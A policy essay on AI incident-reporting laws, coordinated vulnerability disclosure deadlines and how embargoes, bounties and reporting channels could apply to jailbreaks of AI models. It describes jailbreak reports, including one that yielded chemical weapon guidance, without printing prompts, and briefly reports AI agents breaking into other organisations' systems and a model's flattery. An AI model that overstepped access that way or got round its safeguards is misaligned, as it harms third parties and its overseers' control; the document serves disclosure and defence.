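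The Code defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories have to report near misses only as background to an actual serious incident. They also have to update the safety report they gave the AI Office about a model if they have good reason to think their stated reasons for accepting its risks no longer hold. This is the closest thing to a duty to report a newly discovered ability. The update has no fixed deadline comparable to the five or 15 days, and the company publishes a summary of it only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

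California bans large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that honestly described its safeguards in January and learns in June that they had failed has not broken this rule, and the incident-reporting section does not require it to correct the January statement. Repeating the claim in July would be much harder to defend.

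A narrow definition can keep a state office with few AI specialists from wasting its time on reports of stolen laptops. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". But Arnold and Llerena argue that if a law requires reports only of mass harm, governments will learn little from it that they would not learn from the news. They would base the duty to report on how much a finding changes people's understanding of the risk, and would include unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safeguards. That seems right for a report with four short items, which takes very little work to file. More demanding duties, such as a full investigation, could keep the narrower definition.

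Even with a broader trigger, most reports would go only to authorities. The GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act require companies to tell affected people, but the three state laws and the Code do not. California's office may pass reports to other agencies, the governor, the legislature or the federal government, and New York's may share them with other government bodies. A company that builds on the model could therefore keep using it for months without knowing that its developer had told three states about a fatal loss of control. The victim of an attack might not be told either. If the Code's five-day deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, which OpenAI's security team recorded by 12 August, the AI Office would have had a report by 17 August, but Services Australia would not yet have received its email.

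### What is known of the filings

Almost nothing about the filings made so far is public. California runs a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, where developers and members of the public can report incidents. The developers' reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said there that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her remark doesn't show that anyone broke the law, because developers would have had nothing to report if no incident had met the definition.

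Several known incidents apparently triggered no duty to report. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover cases in which models from Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems, or one in May 2026 in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website.

The first official figures should come in 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services begins its yearly reports. These will not name the models, as Johnson (2025) noted in CalMatters. They may reveal very little if the office has received only two or three reports, because even a general description could identify the company. New York's and Illinois' figures will start later still. It is not public whether any company has filed a serious incident report with the EU's AI Office. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice (Ziosi, 2026), concludes that California still needs to make sure the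 government gets enough information about serious incidents.

Even if the incidents stay confidential, each authority could publish the number of reports it received, the number it judged to meet the definition, and the median time from discovery to filing. Outsiders could then distinguish a year with few incidents from one in which many went unreported.

### Why a company might not write things down

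Many of these deadlines start when a company becomes aware of a problem, and the best evidence of awareness is usually a document. An engineer who writes "our agent may have broken into a customer's network" has probably triggered a deadline, and has also created evidence for anyone who later sues. California's exemption from public records requests prevents a journalist from getting the report from the state, but a court can still order the company to produce its own copy.

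Suppose a company thinks that a written record would add five percentage points to its chance of losing a $200 million lawsuit. The record then has an expected cost of $10 million, ten times California's maximum fine for an unreported incident. A company that cared only about money would discourage staff from keeping such records, or would have its lawyers run every investigation in the hope of keeping the results confidential. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models, or $600 million for a company with turnover of $20 billion. A 2% chance of being caught and fined that much would have an expected cost of $12 million, more than the $10 million expected cost of the record.

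OpenAI's experience may strengthen the reluctance. It publicly described the Hugging Face break-in even though California did not require a report, and the state sued it in November. But the suit concerns the break-in and the company's safeguards, and silence might not have protected OpenAI for long because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion.

The argument is weaker for incidents with an outside victim, because the victim has records too, and a court may treat a failure to investigate as negligence. It is stronger for jailbreaks, hidden abilities and gaps in safeguards, which a company can discover without anyone else knowing. Current laws also mostly don't cover these findings, and extending the laws to them without protecting those who report could make companies search less.

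Arnold and Llerena identify a related problem with risk assessments. SB 53 makes large developers send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, so a company that assesses less has less to send. They want minimum requirements for the assessments, and would let companies anonymise and combine some reports so that no company is worse off for assessing its risks thoroughly. A rule that a report is not an admission, as in drug safety, would also help, though it would not keep the underlying facts out of court.

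As another check, California protects employees who assess or manage these risks from retaliation if they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible colleagues. Large developers there must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who reported every month, and report to the company's directors every quarter. Illinois will require the same. An engineer whose manager tells her not to put a finding in writing can use that channel, and her report will be a dated record of what the company knew.

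## Fixing before publishing: the deadlines of software security

The reporting laws mostly don't cover weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, such as an unused jailbreak. In software security, the custom has long been that whoever finds such a flaw reports it privately to the program's maker, who has a fixed number of days to fix it before the finder publishes the details. Security researchers call this practice coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) and the period of secrecy an embargo.

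### Full disclosure and secrecy

In the early 1990s, many software makers ignored reports of flaws. Some researchers turned to full disclosure, which meant immediately publishing everything they knew, often with code for a working attack, on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Administrators could then protect themselves, and embarrassment gave the maker a reason to fix the flaw quickly. But attackers also got the details before there was a patch. Makers generally wanted flaws kept secret until a patch was ready, but that would have let a maker keep a flaw secret indefinitely by never writing a patch.

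CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled reports of flaws since 1988, adopted a compromise in October 2000. In an announcement on Bugtraq, CERT/CC (2000) promised to publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It still refused to publish attack code, as Government Technology reported at the time. According to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC doesn't wait for a patch because researchers who see no prospect of responsible publication often feel they have to publish the flaw themselves to force the maker to act.

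Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, came to a similar view from experience. For over a decade, its researchers had let makers choose the publication date. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to the team's policy page (Google Project Zero, 2019). *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) observes that almost all coordinated disclosure now includes a fixed deadline.

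### From private report to public advisory

Suppose a researcher finds that a specially made image can give an attacker control of a phone. She sends the phone's maker a description, the steps to reproduce the flaw, and a deadline. If nobody replies, she can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to find the right person.

The maker's engineers reproduce the flaw, decide how urgent it is relative to other unrepaired flaws, and write and test a patch. The maker then releases the patch with an advisory, a public notice that lists the affected versions and explains how to protect them. The flaw also gets a number in a public catalogue called CVE, so that everyone can refer to it unambiguously. The phones stay vulnerable until their owners install the patch.

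The procedure gets harder if twenty phone makers use the same faulty image software. CERT/CC will give advance notice to anyone it trusts who can contribute to the solution, and sometimes to operators of critical infrastructure. Project Zero normally refuses to tell third parties because it has seen such sharing cause leaks and delay patches. In *vulnerability embargos are dead* (2026), the security blogger Jericho describes two other ways an embargo can fail. One maker may publish its fix before the others are ready, or it may release a patch without mentioning the flaw, which attackers then find by examining the patch.

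### The deadlines compared

| Policy | Normal deadline | If attackers are already using the flaw | Extension | Wait between patch and full details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Sooner, with no set number | Negotiable, for example if a technical standard has to change | None set |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 7 days | 14 days, if a patch was due by then | 30 days |
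| Project Zero, since 13 November 2026 | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | Google's general policy (7 days) | None, except in rare cases | None |
| Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | 90 days | 7 days, with 7 more if the maker is working on a fix | 14 days, if the maker is making progress | 45 days |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | 7 days, with 7 more if the maker is working on a fix | 14 days, if the maker is making progress | 30 days |

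Project Zero introduced its 14-day extension after makers complained about awkward timing, such as a monthly update due two days after the deadline. Of the 1,927 flaws the team counted between February 2015 and July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the extension. The team published only 60, or 3%, without a patch. It has extended deadlines beyond its normal rules in just ten cases, including the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre, for which it allowed 216 days.

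These figures don't prove that deadlines make software safer overall. One maker's response became 40% faster over seven years, but other things changed in that time too. Project Zero acknowledges that some makers fix the flaws it reports before those that have no deadline, so part of the improvement may come from delaying other fixes.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets deadlines for flaws that the company's models find in other people's software. A human researcher generally checks each report before it goes out, and Anthropic agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending them a large batch of reports. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. The policy sets no deadline for publishing jailbreaks or other faults in Claude itself.

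### Announcing that a flaw exists

In July 2025, Google's Project Zero began a trial of announcing each flaw about a week after reporting it to the maker. Each announcement gives the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. According to the team's *Reporting Transparency* page, it told Apple about a flaw in its image software on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

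The trial addresses a delay that the team calls the upstream patch gap. A chip maker may finish a patch for its driver, but phone owners get it only after their phone maker builds it into an update. Phone makers can prepare sooner if they know a patch is coming. Willis (2025) described the notice as "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", because the team withholds anything it believes would materially help someone find the flaw. He conceded that the notice may bring unwelcome attention to makers whose patches no other company depends on.

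AI developers could use the same kind of notice. Businesses that build on a model are in a similar position to the phone makers, and if they knew that a jailbreak existed, they could add their own filters or postpone a risky feature. Attackers already assume that every large model has jailbreaks, so they would learn little from hearing that one does. A notice that a particular model will now explain how to make nerve agents is more dangerous, because attackers would learn where to look. In such a case, the public notice should give only the model and the dates.

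### How AI strained the deadlines in 2026

Fixed deadlines are based on the assumptions that a flaw will probably stay secret while the maker repairs it and that the maker receives a manageable number of reports. AI has weakened both assumptions. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year. Attackers can also use language models to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Project Zero therefore abolished the 30 days it used to allow for installing a patch, arguing that that period creates a false sense of secrecy.

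The change shifts much of the pressure onto users. Under the old rules, if a maker released a patch on day 85, Project Zero published the details on day 115, giving users 30 days to install the patch. Now it publishes on day 90, which gives them five days. Publication also no longer depends on whether a flaw is fixed, because the team and the maker often needed several rounds of messages to agree on whether it was.

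Project Zero is shortening the deadline gradually because makers warned that a sudden cut would expose users to unpatched flaws. They also feared that a company unable to meet the deadline might stop trying, or might neglect more serious flaws that had no deadline.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives similar reasons for its own cut: models can help write fixes, and different people increasingly find the same flaw. Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that users can install it. The two policies treat severity differently. Anthropic sets a shorter deadline for serious flaws, while Silvanovich argues that severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. That is true, but severity does affect how much damage they can do, which is a good reason to fix the worst flaws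 first.

Shorter deadlines help only if makers can work faster. CERT/CC still considers 45 days tough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter period would help. Red Hat, which sells open-source software, has also objected, with Fox (2026) arguing in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed does not remove the need for a process based on people and trust. A model may write a patch in minutes, but the operator of a power station still has to test it and find a safe time to install it. Anthropic accepts this and will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and for flaws in technical standards.

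Anthropic has also had trouble meeting its own deadlines. In November it was still holding reports of serious flaws that were past its existing 90-day deadline, and it gave the maintainers 30 more days. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that those flaws had already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one.

### Six events and how to tell skill from luck

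A software vendor that fixes a flaw before anyone attacks it may have been skillful or just lucky. Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, developed a way to tell the difference. Their model tracks six events: the vendor learns of the flaw (V), a fix is ready (F), the fix is deployed (D), the public learns of the flaw (P), an exploit becomes public (X), and someone observes attacks (A).

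Six events can come in 720 orders. A maker cannot prepare a fix for a flaw it doesn't know about or deploy a fix that isn't ready, which leaves 120. The model in CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* also assumes that public news of a flaw reaches the maker immediately and that a published exploit immediately alerts the public, which leaves 70.

Householder and Spring then list twelve preferences, such as having a fix ready before the public learns of the flaw. The order V, F, D, P, X, A satisfies all twelve. The order A, X, P, V, F, D, in which attacks come first and the maker learns of the flaw only from a public exploit, satisfies none.

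CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* works out what luck alone would achieve by supposing that every event still possible is equally likely to happen next. To deploy a fix before the public learns of the flaw, the maker has to take three steps: learn of the flaw, prepare a fix and deploy it. Leaving out attacks, which don't affect the result, three events are equally likely to come next at each step: the maker's own progress, public awareness or a published exploit. The maker therefore succeeds with probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 3.7%, the figure CERT/CC gives.

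Skill is how far the maker's record exceeds chance, as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

> skill = (observed rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate)

A score of 0 is no better than luck, and 1 is a perfect record. CERT/CC's *Observing CVD in the Wild* applies the model to 2,694 flaws that Microsoft patched between March 2017 and May 2020. In 2,610 cases, or 96.9%, Microsoft had a fix ready before the public knew about the flaw. Only 11.1% would be expected by luck, so Microsoft's score is about 0.965.

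This comparison overstates makers' skill because real-world events are not equally likely, and attackers never use most flaws. CERT/CC's *Benchmarking CVD* cites research suggesting that about 95% of flaws are not attacked before a fix is deployed, which would give the average maker a skill score of 0.94 on that measure. CERT/CC therefore suggests comparing makers with one another once there is enough data.

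Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023), in *The CVE Wayback Machine*, tested the model on 63 flaws that attackers had used. They recorded the attacks over two years on a changing set of servers rented from Amazon and left open to connections. By the model's measure, disclosure worked only 56% of the time, which was still better than chance. But existing network filters could have stopped 95% of the attack traffic, because most of it came after the filters had been updated. It is therefore more useful to know how many attacks came before the fix than whether the first one did.

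### A jailbreak in the same model

Suppose a researcher reports a prompt that makes a chatbot write malware. The six events still apply, but several of them change.

| Event | Ordinary software | Hosted model | Downloaded copies of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| V: maker aware | The maker reads the report | The same, though other developers may have the same weakness | The same |
| F: fix ready | The patch passes its tests | A filter or retrained model blocks most attempts | The developer has a safer version |
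| D: fix deployed | Users install the patch over weeks or months | The developer switches it on for everyone | Never complete |
| P: public aware | An advisory or news report appears | The same | The same |
| X: exploit public | Someone posts attack code | Someone posts the prompt, which anyone can copy | The same |
| A: attacks observed | Victims or security firms notice | The developer may find them in its logs | The developer cannot see them |

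CERT/CC's *What Does Success Mean in CVD?* calls the ability to deploy fixes without any action by users "a rare engineering feat". The developer of a hosted model has this ability by default. It can deploy a fix as soon as the fix is ready, so the two events practically become one. The developer then needs to complete only two steps before the public finds out, and the chance of doing so by luck rises from 3.7% to 11.1% (1/3 × 1/3). Protecting everyone before publication is therefore weaker evidence of skill for a hosted model than for a phone. The model's developer can provide better evidence by using its logs to count how often the jailbreak succeeded before and after the fix.

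The word "fix" is less precise for a jailbreak than for a software bug. Cattell and colleagues note that repairing a model can mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose, and that models lack a clear line between exploited and unexploited states. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), a paper on what AI can learn from security's debates about openness, distinguishes the flaw in a system from the attack that reveals it. A filter that recognises one prompt stops that attack but leaves the flaw, so the jailbreak may work again when reworded.

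The filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and the developer can suspend an account after the first dozen. But the calculation shows why a developer should call a jailbreak fixed only after testing reworded versions and confirming that its monitoring catches persistent attackers.

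If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, each company has its own status for whether it knows about the flaw (V), has a fix ready (F) and has deployed the fix (D). CERT/CC advises tracking each maker separately when a flaw affects several of them. The same would work here, since one developer may have finished its fix before another has read the report.

### What carries over to AI models

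The case for an embargo applies well to hosted models, because a short period of secrecy can protect every user, but the case is much weaker for a long embargo, because users don't have to install the fix. The wait between patch and publication, which Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about, is therefore largely unnecessary. A fix to a hosted model also reveals less than a software patch, because attackers can't download the new filter and compare it with the old one. Someone who already has the prompt will notice that it has stopped working, but others will learn little.

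Project Zero's defence of publishing unrepaired flaws does not apply well to jailbreaks. The team argues that its reports typically describe one part of an attack, and that anyone able to build the rest could have managed without the report. But a jailbreak prompt may be a complete attack that takes no skill to use. When an embargo on a jailbreak expires, the developer should describe the weakness and the affected models, but it can withhold the exact prompt while the prompt still works on a widely used model.

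The limits below run from day zero unless the table gives another starting point. They are judgements, because nobody has yet measured how long different kinds of jailbreak stay secret.

| Situation | Longest embargo | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted model that a new filter or an older version can repair | 7 days after the repair, and no more than 30 in total | The developer controls every copy |
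| A hosted model that needs retraining | 90 days, with a notice that the problem exists within 7 | Retraining is slow, but users can take precautions |
| A jailbreak that works on several companies' hosted models | 45 days after the other developers hear of it | The slowest developer needs time |
| A jailbreak that criminals are already using | 7 days, or 14 if a repair is nearly ready | Secrecy no longer keeps it from attackers |
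| An open-weight model | 30 days, whether or not a corrected version exists | Only outside defenders can use the time |

The 30-day limit for a hosted model is realistic. Fable 5 returned with its new filter about 20 days after Amazon reported the jailbreak, despite a dispute with the government in between. Anthropic will expect maintainers of free software, many of them volunteers, to repair a serious flaw in 30 days, so a large company that controls every copy of its model has little reason to ask for more time. The seven days after the repair give its engineers time to try reworded versions of the jailbreak. Faults like GPT-4o's flattery do not need an embargo.

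A jailbreak that affects several companies needs a longer deadline because everyone is safe only once the slowest company has finished its repair. If each of four developers has an 80% chance of finishing within 30 days, the chance that all four will is only 41% (0.8⁴). If 45 days raises each developer's chance to 95%, the combined chance rises to 81%. Waiting still longer would gain less and give the jailbreak more time to leak. All four should work to the same date, and if one misses it, the others can describe the general weakness publicly without releasing the prompt.

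With open-weight models, requiring a fix before publication would keep the problem secret forever, because some downloaded copies will never be updated. The 30 days are for outside defenders, such as the maker of a hospital program that the model is good at attacking. A jailbreak alone seldom justifies waiting even that long, since anyone with the weights can already remove the safeguards by retraining the model. Help with biological weapons is an exception for both kinds of model. The developer should disclose on schedule that the problem exists but keep the details private for as long as they remain dangerous.

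These limits are harder to enforce than software deadlines. Project Zero can publish a flaw in Apple's software whether or not Apple is ready, but an AI developer that finds a fault in its own model can extend the embargo without anyone knowing. A public list like Project Zero's would make secret extensions harder. Within a week of day zero, the developer would post the model's name, the date it found the fault and the date the embargo ends, so anyone could see if it missed that date.

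## When someone outside the company found the risk

When a researcher, a customer or a government tester finds the risk, the developer loses much of its control over the publication date, because the finder can publish too. The two sides then have to agree on how long the embargo will last. If they can't, the developer's deadline is the day the finder plans to publish.

Secrecy also protects less when an outsider has found a jailbreak with an ordinary account, because others could find it too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using simple combinations of public techniques. With so many available, hiding one for months probably does little to stop a determined attacker.

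How long the finder can wait to tell others depends on who they are. A researcher who wants credit for a discovery can usually wait a few weeks, but a business customer may not be able to. If a clinic has built an assistant on a developer's model and the assistant starts telling patients to skip doses, the clinic has to warn its patients that day. The developer then has no good reason to keep the fault from its other customers, so it should publish a short notice at once, even if the repair will take a month.

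A government tester can brief officials with the power to force a model offline, as they did with Fable 5. A developer should therefore ask the tester at the start whom it will tell and what it plans to publish.

The developer also needs to know whether the finder has already told anyone else. Organisations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that this information was critical for deciding which reports to handle first. But of the 12 reporting systems Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only CERT/CC's and Google's include a question about it.

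### Finding somewhere to report

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) studied how 264 companies that build AI products receive reports of flaws. They took the companies from product lists by the research firm Gartner and looked for each company's reporting policy on its website, through search engines and on the main platforms for bug bounties (payments to outsiders for finding flaws).

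Researchers found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies they reviewed, or 36%. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 8% gave only a contact address. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies.

Companies that build the underlying models did better. Of these, 48% mentioned AI risks and only 8% had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science and machine-learning platforms. Missing channels matter to model developers because a fault that someone notices in an app may come from the underlying model. Piao and colleagues want app companies to forward such reports, or at least to say whose model they use.

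Some policies mention AI faults only to exclude them. Of the eleven companies that mentioned jailbreaks, three accepted reports about them. By contrast, policies accepted 91% of the AI faults they described in traditional security terms, such as access to another customer's data. Companies most often rejected a type of report because it had no demonstrable impact or because the model was behaving as expected. They were least likely to accept reports about what models say. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues compared with the policies, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems.

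The study covers written policies, and companies sometimes do better in practice. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has fixed AI flaws of a kind its policy doesn't mention. The 2026 version covers policy changes only until August 2025. Since then, OpenAI (2026) has launched a public bounty for safety and abuse risks that are not security flaws, and Anthropic has opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

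Large gaps remained in August 2026, when Barton-Cooper and Gleave published their account. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. SpaceXAI asked people to report problems with its models to an email address instead. Barton-Cooper had used that address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, so he couldn't tell whether anyone at the company had read the report or acted on it.

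Outsiders with better connections to developers also have trouble getting them to act. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several large developers. He finds that the companies listen, but decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak involving biological or chemical weapons. This slightly overstates the problem at Anthropic. A May 2026 version of its security bounty policy excludes jailbreaks from rewards but gives an email address for reporting them. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of security flaws within three business days, though it is unclear whether this covers jailbreaks.

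### What the finder may say

A finder who does reach the company may have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and the terms vary greatly even within one company.

| Channel | Who can report | When the finder may publish | May the finder tell other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Anyone | After coordinating the date with Anthropic | Yes |
| Anthropic, security flaws in its systems | Almost anyone | After Anthropic confirms in writing | Yes, about similar flaws in their services |
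| Anthropic, biological and chemical jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Only with Anthropic's consent | Unclear |
| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Only with OpenAI's consent | Unclear |

None of these channels sets a date after which the finder is free to publish. This matters less for the first two, because a finder who has signed nothing can still publish, at the risk of losing the company's protection from legal action. The other two require a signed agreement. Anthropic's covers "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)", and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* requires confidentiality for all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". In July, OpenAI (2026) made that programme permanent, kept it private, and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

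The agreements could also keep a warning from other developers. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that bypasses the biological safeguards on four companies' models and submits it to one company's bounty program. She may need that company's permission to tell the other three, and the company has little commercial reason to grant it quickly.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones because of outside pressure, since the company needed to show that it had a credible process after the suspension of Fable 5. The timing supports this. But biological instructions also stay dangerous for longer than software flaws. That can justify keeping the prompt and the model's answers secret while the danger lasts, but not stopping a researcher from saying, a year after the repair, that the jailbreak existed and took the company five months to fix.

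### The companies' case

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the main argument for confidentiality, which is that criminals could use a published jailbreak before the developer fixes the vulnerability. Confidentiality also makes sense when a company gives researchers access to a system it hasn't released. In an earlier bounty, Anthropic let participants attack classifiers it had not yet deployed publicly.

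Both reasons stop applying, one when the developer repairs the fault and the other when it releases the system. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose agreements that keep full prompts and harmful outputs permanently confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. Researchers could also immediately report the weakness to governments and to any other developer whose models share it. The companies would lose little safety by agreeing to this, and might attract more skilled testers. One participant in an online discussion of OpenAI's biology bounty wrote that the work was well within their interests but that signing such an agreement "is a lot to ask".

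Google's argument is about whether to pay for reports of jailbreaks, not whether to keep them secret. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the company excludes jailbreaks from its bug bounty programme but encourages people to report them in other ways. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google's reason is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on the reporting buttons in its products. Its policy, as Piao and colleagues quote it, adds that a jailbreak affects only the "user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

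Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given just a few examples. Both sides are probably partly right. Anthropic filtered out Amazon's technique within about three weeks, but nobody knows how to remove the underlying weakness that quickly. A slow repair may justify allowing more time or paying for reports differently, but developers should still have a proper channel, because they can add a temporary filter and warn customers in the meantime. The point about the user's own session holds when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing, but not when they obtain instructions for a weapon, which put other people in danger.

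Google's feedback buttons are also a poor way to report a serious jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave could use them to mark an answer as unsafe but not to explain the method that had produced it. They got no acknowledgement and could not find out whether anyone had acted on the report. A separate form for illegal content warned that submitting it did not guarantee any action.

### Standard reports and legal protection

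Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors developed a set of remedies in 2025. The first is a standard flaw report, which gives the affected system, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the policy it violates, and labels that help the developer decide how urgent it is.

The finder should also report how often a fault in a model's answers occurs. If a prompt produces a forbidden answer in 30 of 50 attempts, the true rate is probably between 46% and 74%. The developer can repeat the test, which makes it harder to dismiss the report as a fluke. The finder can also repeat it after the repair. If the rate has fallen only to 40%, she has good grounds to object when the company calls the problem fixed.

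The second remedy is legal protection, or safe harbour. Many companies' terms of use forbid reverse engineering and automated data collection, both of which researchers may have to do. Longpre and Appel want companies to promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke the published rules for testing. The proposal also covers punitive account bans, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025). A ban can obstruct research as effectively as a lawsuit, because a researcher without an account can't check whether the repair works.

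Piao and colleagues found safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mention AI, but in only 18% of the others. If a policy excludes jailbreaks, however, its legal protection may not cover the people who look for them.

### One report for everyone affected

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a researcher whose finding affects a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in their forms. To reduce this work, they built FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool released on 1 July 2026. Users first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool refers them to the proper authorities, because even possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime.

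For other flaws, the user must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. FLARE-AI suggests developers, agencies and incident databases to notify, and produces a machine-readable file for them. The user decides who receives the file. The tool does not keep a central store of reports that thieves could steal.

Someone outside the company could report the risk to CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC's specialists review each report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also give the flaw a public catalogue number and publish a notice about it. This would help a researcher who finds a weakness in one chatbot but can't test every product built on the same model.

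At its launch, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Companies do not have to respond to the reports they receive, and FLARE-AI does not replace the incident reports that developers must send to regulators.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house for jailbreaks. It would accept reports all year, check who was submitting them, and grade them by a common standard. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. When the embargo ended, the finder could publish and would receive a bounty funded by the developers. The clearing house would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long they took to fix.

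Longpre and Appel's version, a Disclosure Coordination Center, would cover every kind of AI flaw. For sensitive flaws, it would set the publication date and handle developers' requests for more time. This is the most useful part of either proposal, because it takes the decision away from the company that benefits from the delay. But a center that depends on developers' money might find it hard to refuse their requests. It would be safer to fix the normal embargo in the center's founding rules and to publish every extension and the reason for it.

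### When nobody answers

Suppose a researcher sends a developer a working jailbreak and gets only an automated reply. She can write again to the company's security team, or look for someone who knows a member of staff. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to use personal contacts to get attention for some of their findings. She can also warn other developers whose models have the same weakness. If she still has no answer after two weeks, she can take the report to CERT/CC or to a government testing body, which the company will find harder to ignore.

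As a last resort, the person who found the risk can publish it. If she signed a confidentiality agreement, the company could sue her for breaking it. If she only emailed her report, she made no such promise, though the company might still argue that her tests broke its terms of use. She should state the date she reported the risk to the company. As in a developer's own notice, she should describe the weakness without including the prompt, or name only the model if the jailbreak gets it to help with weapons.

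A default deadline would make it clear when a finder may stop waiting for the company. Without one, ignoring a report can be the company's safest course, and doing so leaves a cooperative finder waiting indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the same fear of lawsuits that discourages written records keeps some companies from replying. Silence may protect these companies less than they think, since an automated reply also proves that the message arrived.

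A reasonable default would give the developer 15 days from day zero to have a person reply, and let the finder publish in general terms 30 days from day zero. Anthropic allows software maintainers the same 15 days, and 30 days is enough to add a filter to a hosted model. A developer that needs longer to retrain its model could get more time by replying with a reason and a date. If CERT/CC took the case, its 45-day period would apply instead. Under this rule, Barton-Cooper could have announced by the end of November 2025 that xAI had not answered a serious report.

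The deadline should apply only to reports that meet the day-zero conditions and include a working demonstration. Otherwise, developers might object that anyone could trigger the deadline with a worthless report, especially now that AI can write thousands of them. Anthropic already reserves the right to close AI-written reports of security flaws that lack a working demonstration.

A more serious objection to publication is that a company that ignored the report has probably not fixed the fault, so attackers would learn of it while they can still exploit it. Publishing a notice that omits the prompt reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Yet refusing to set a deadline will not keep every finder quiet. Many people who find jailbreaks already post them on social media, and Anthropic has warned that without a legitimate, well-paid channel, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the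 black market.

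## Setting the publication date: the harm of publishing early and of waiting

An embargo sets the latest date for publication, but a developer may do less harm by publishing sooner. Software security researchers have data on the attacks that follow early publication and on the risk that others find the flaw during a long wait.

### Attacks before and after publication

In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitras used records from 11 million computers to look for attacks that began before a flaw became public. They took files known to exploit particular flaws and checked when each file first appeared on one of those computers. They found that attackers had exploited 18 flaws before publication, including 11 that nobody had known were exploited that early. eWeek reported from the conference that the attacks began between 19 days and 30 months before publication, and 312 days before on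 average.

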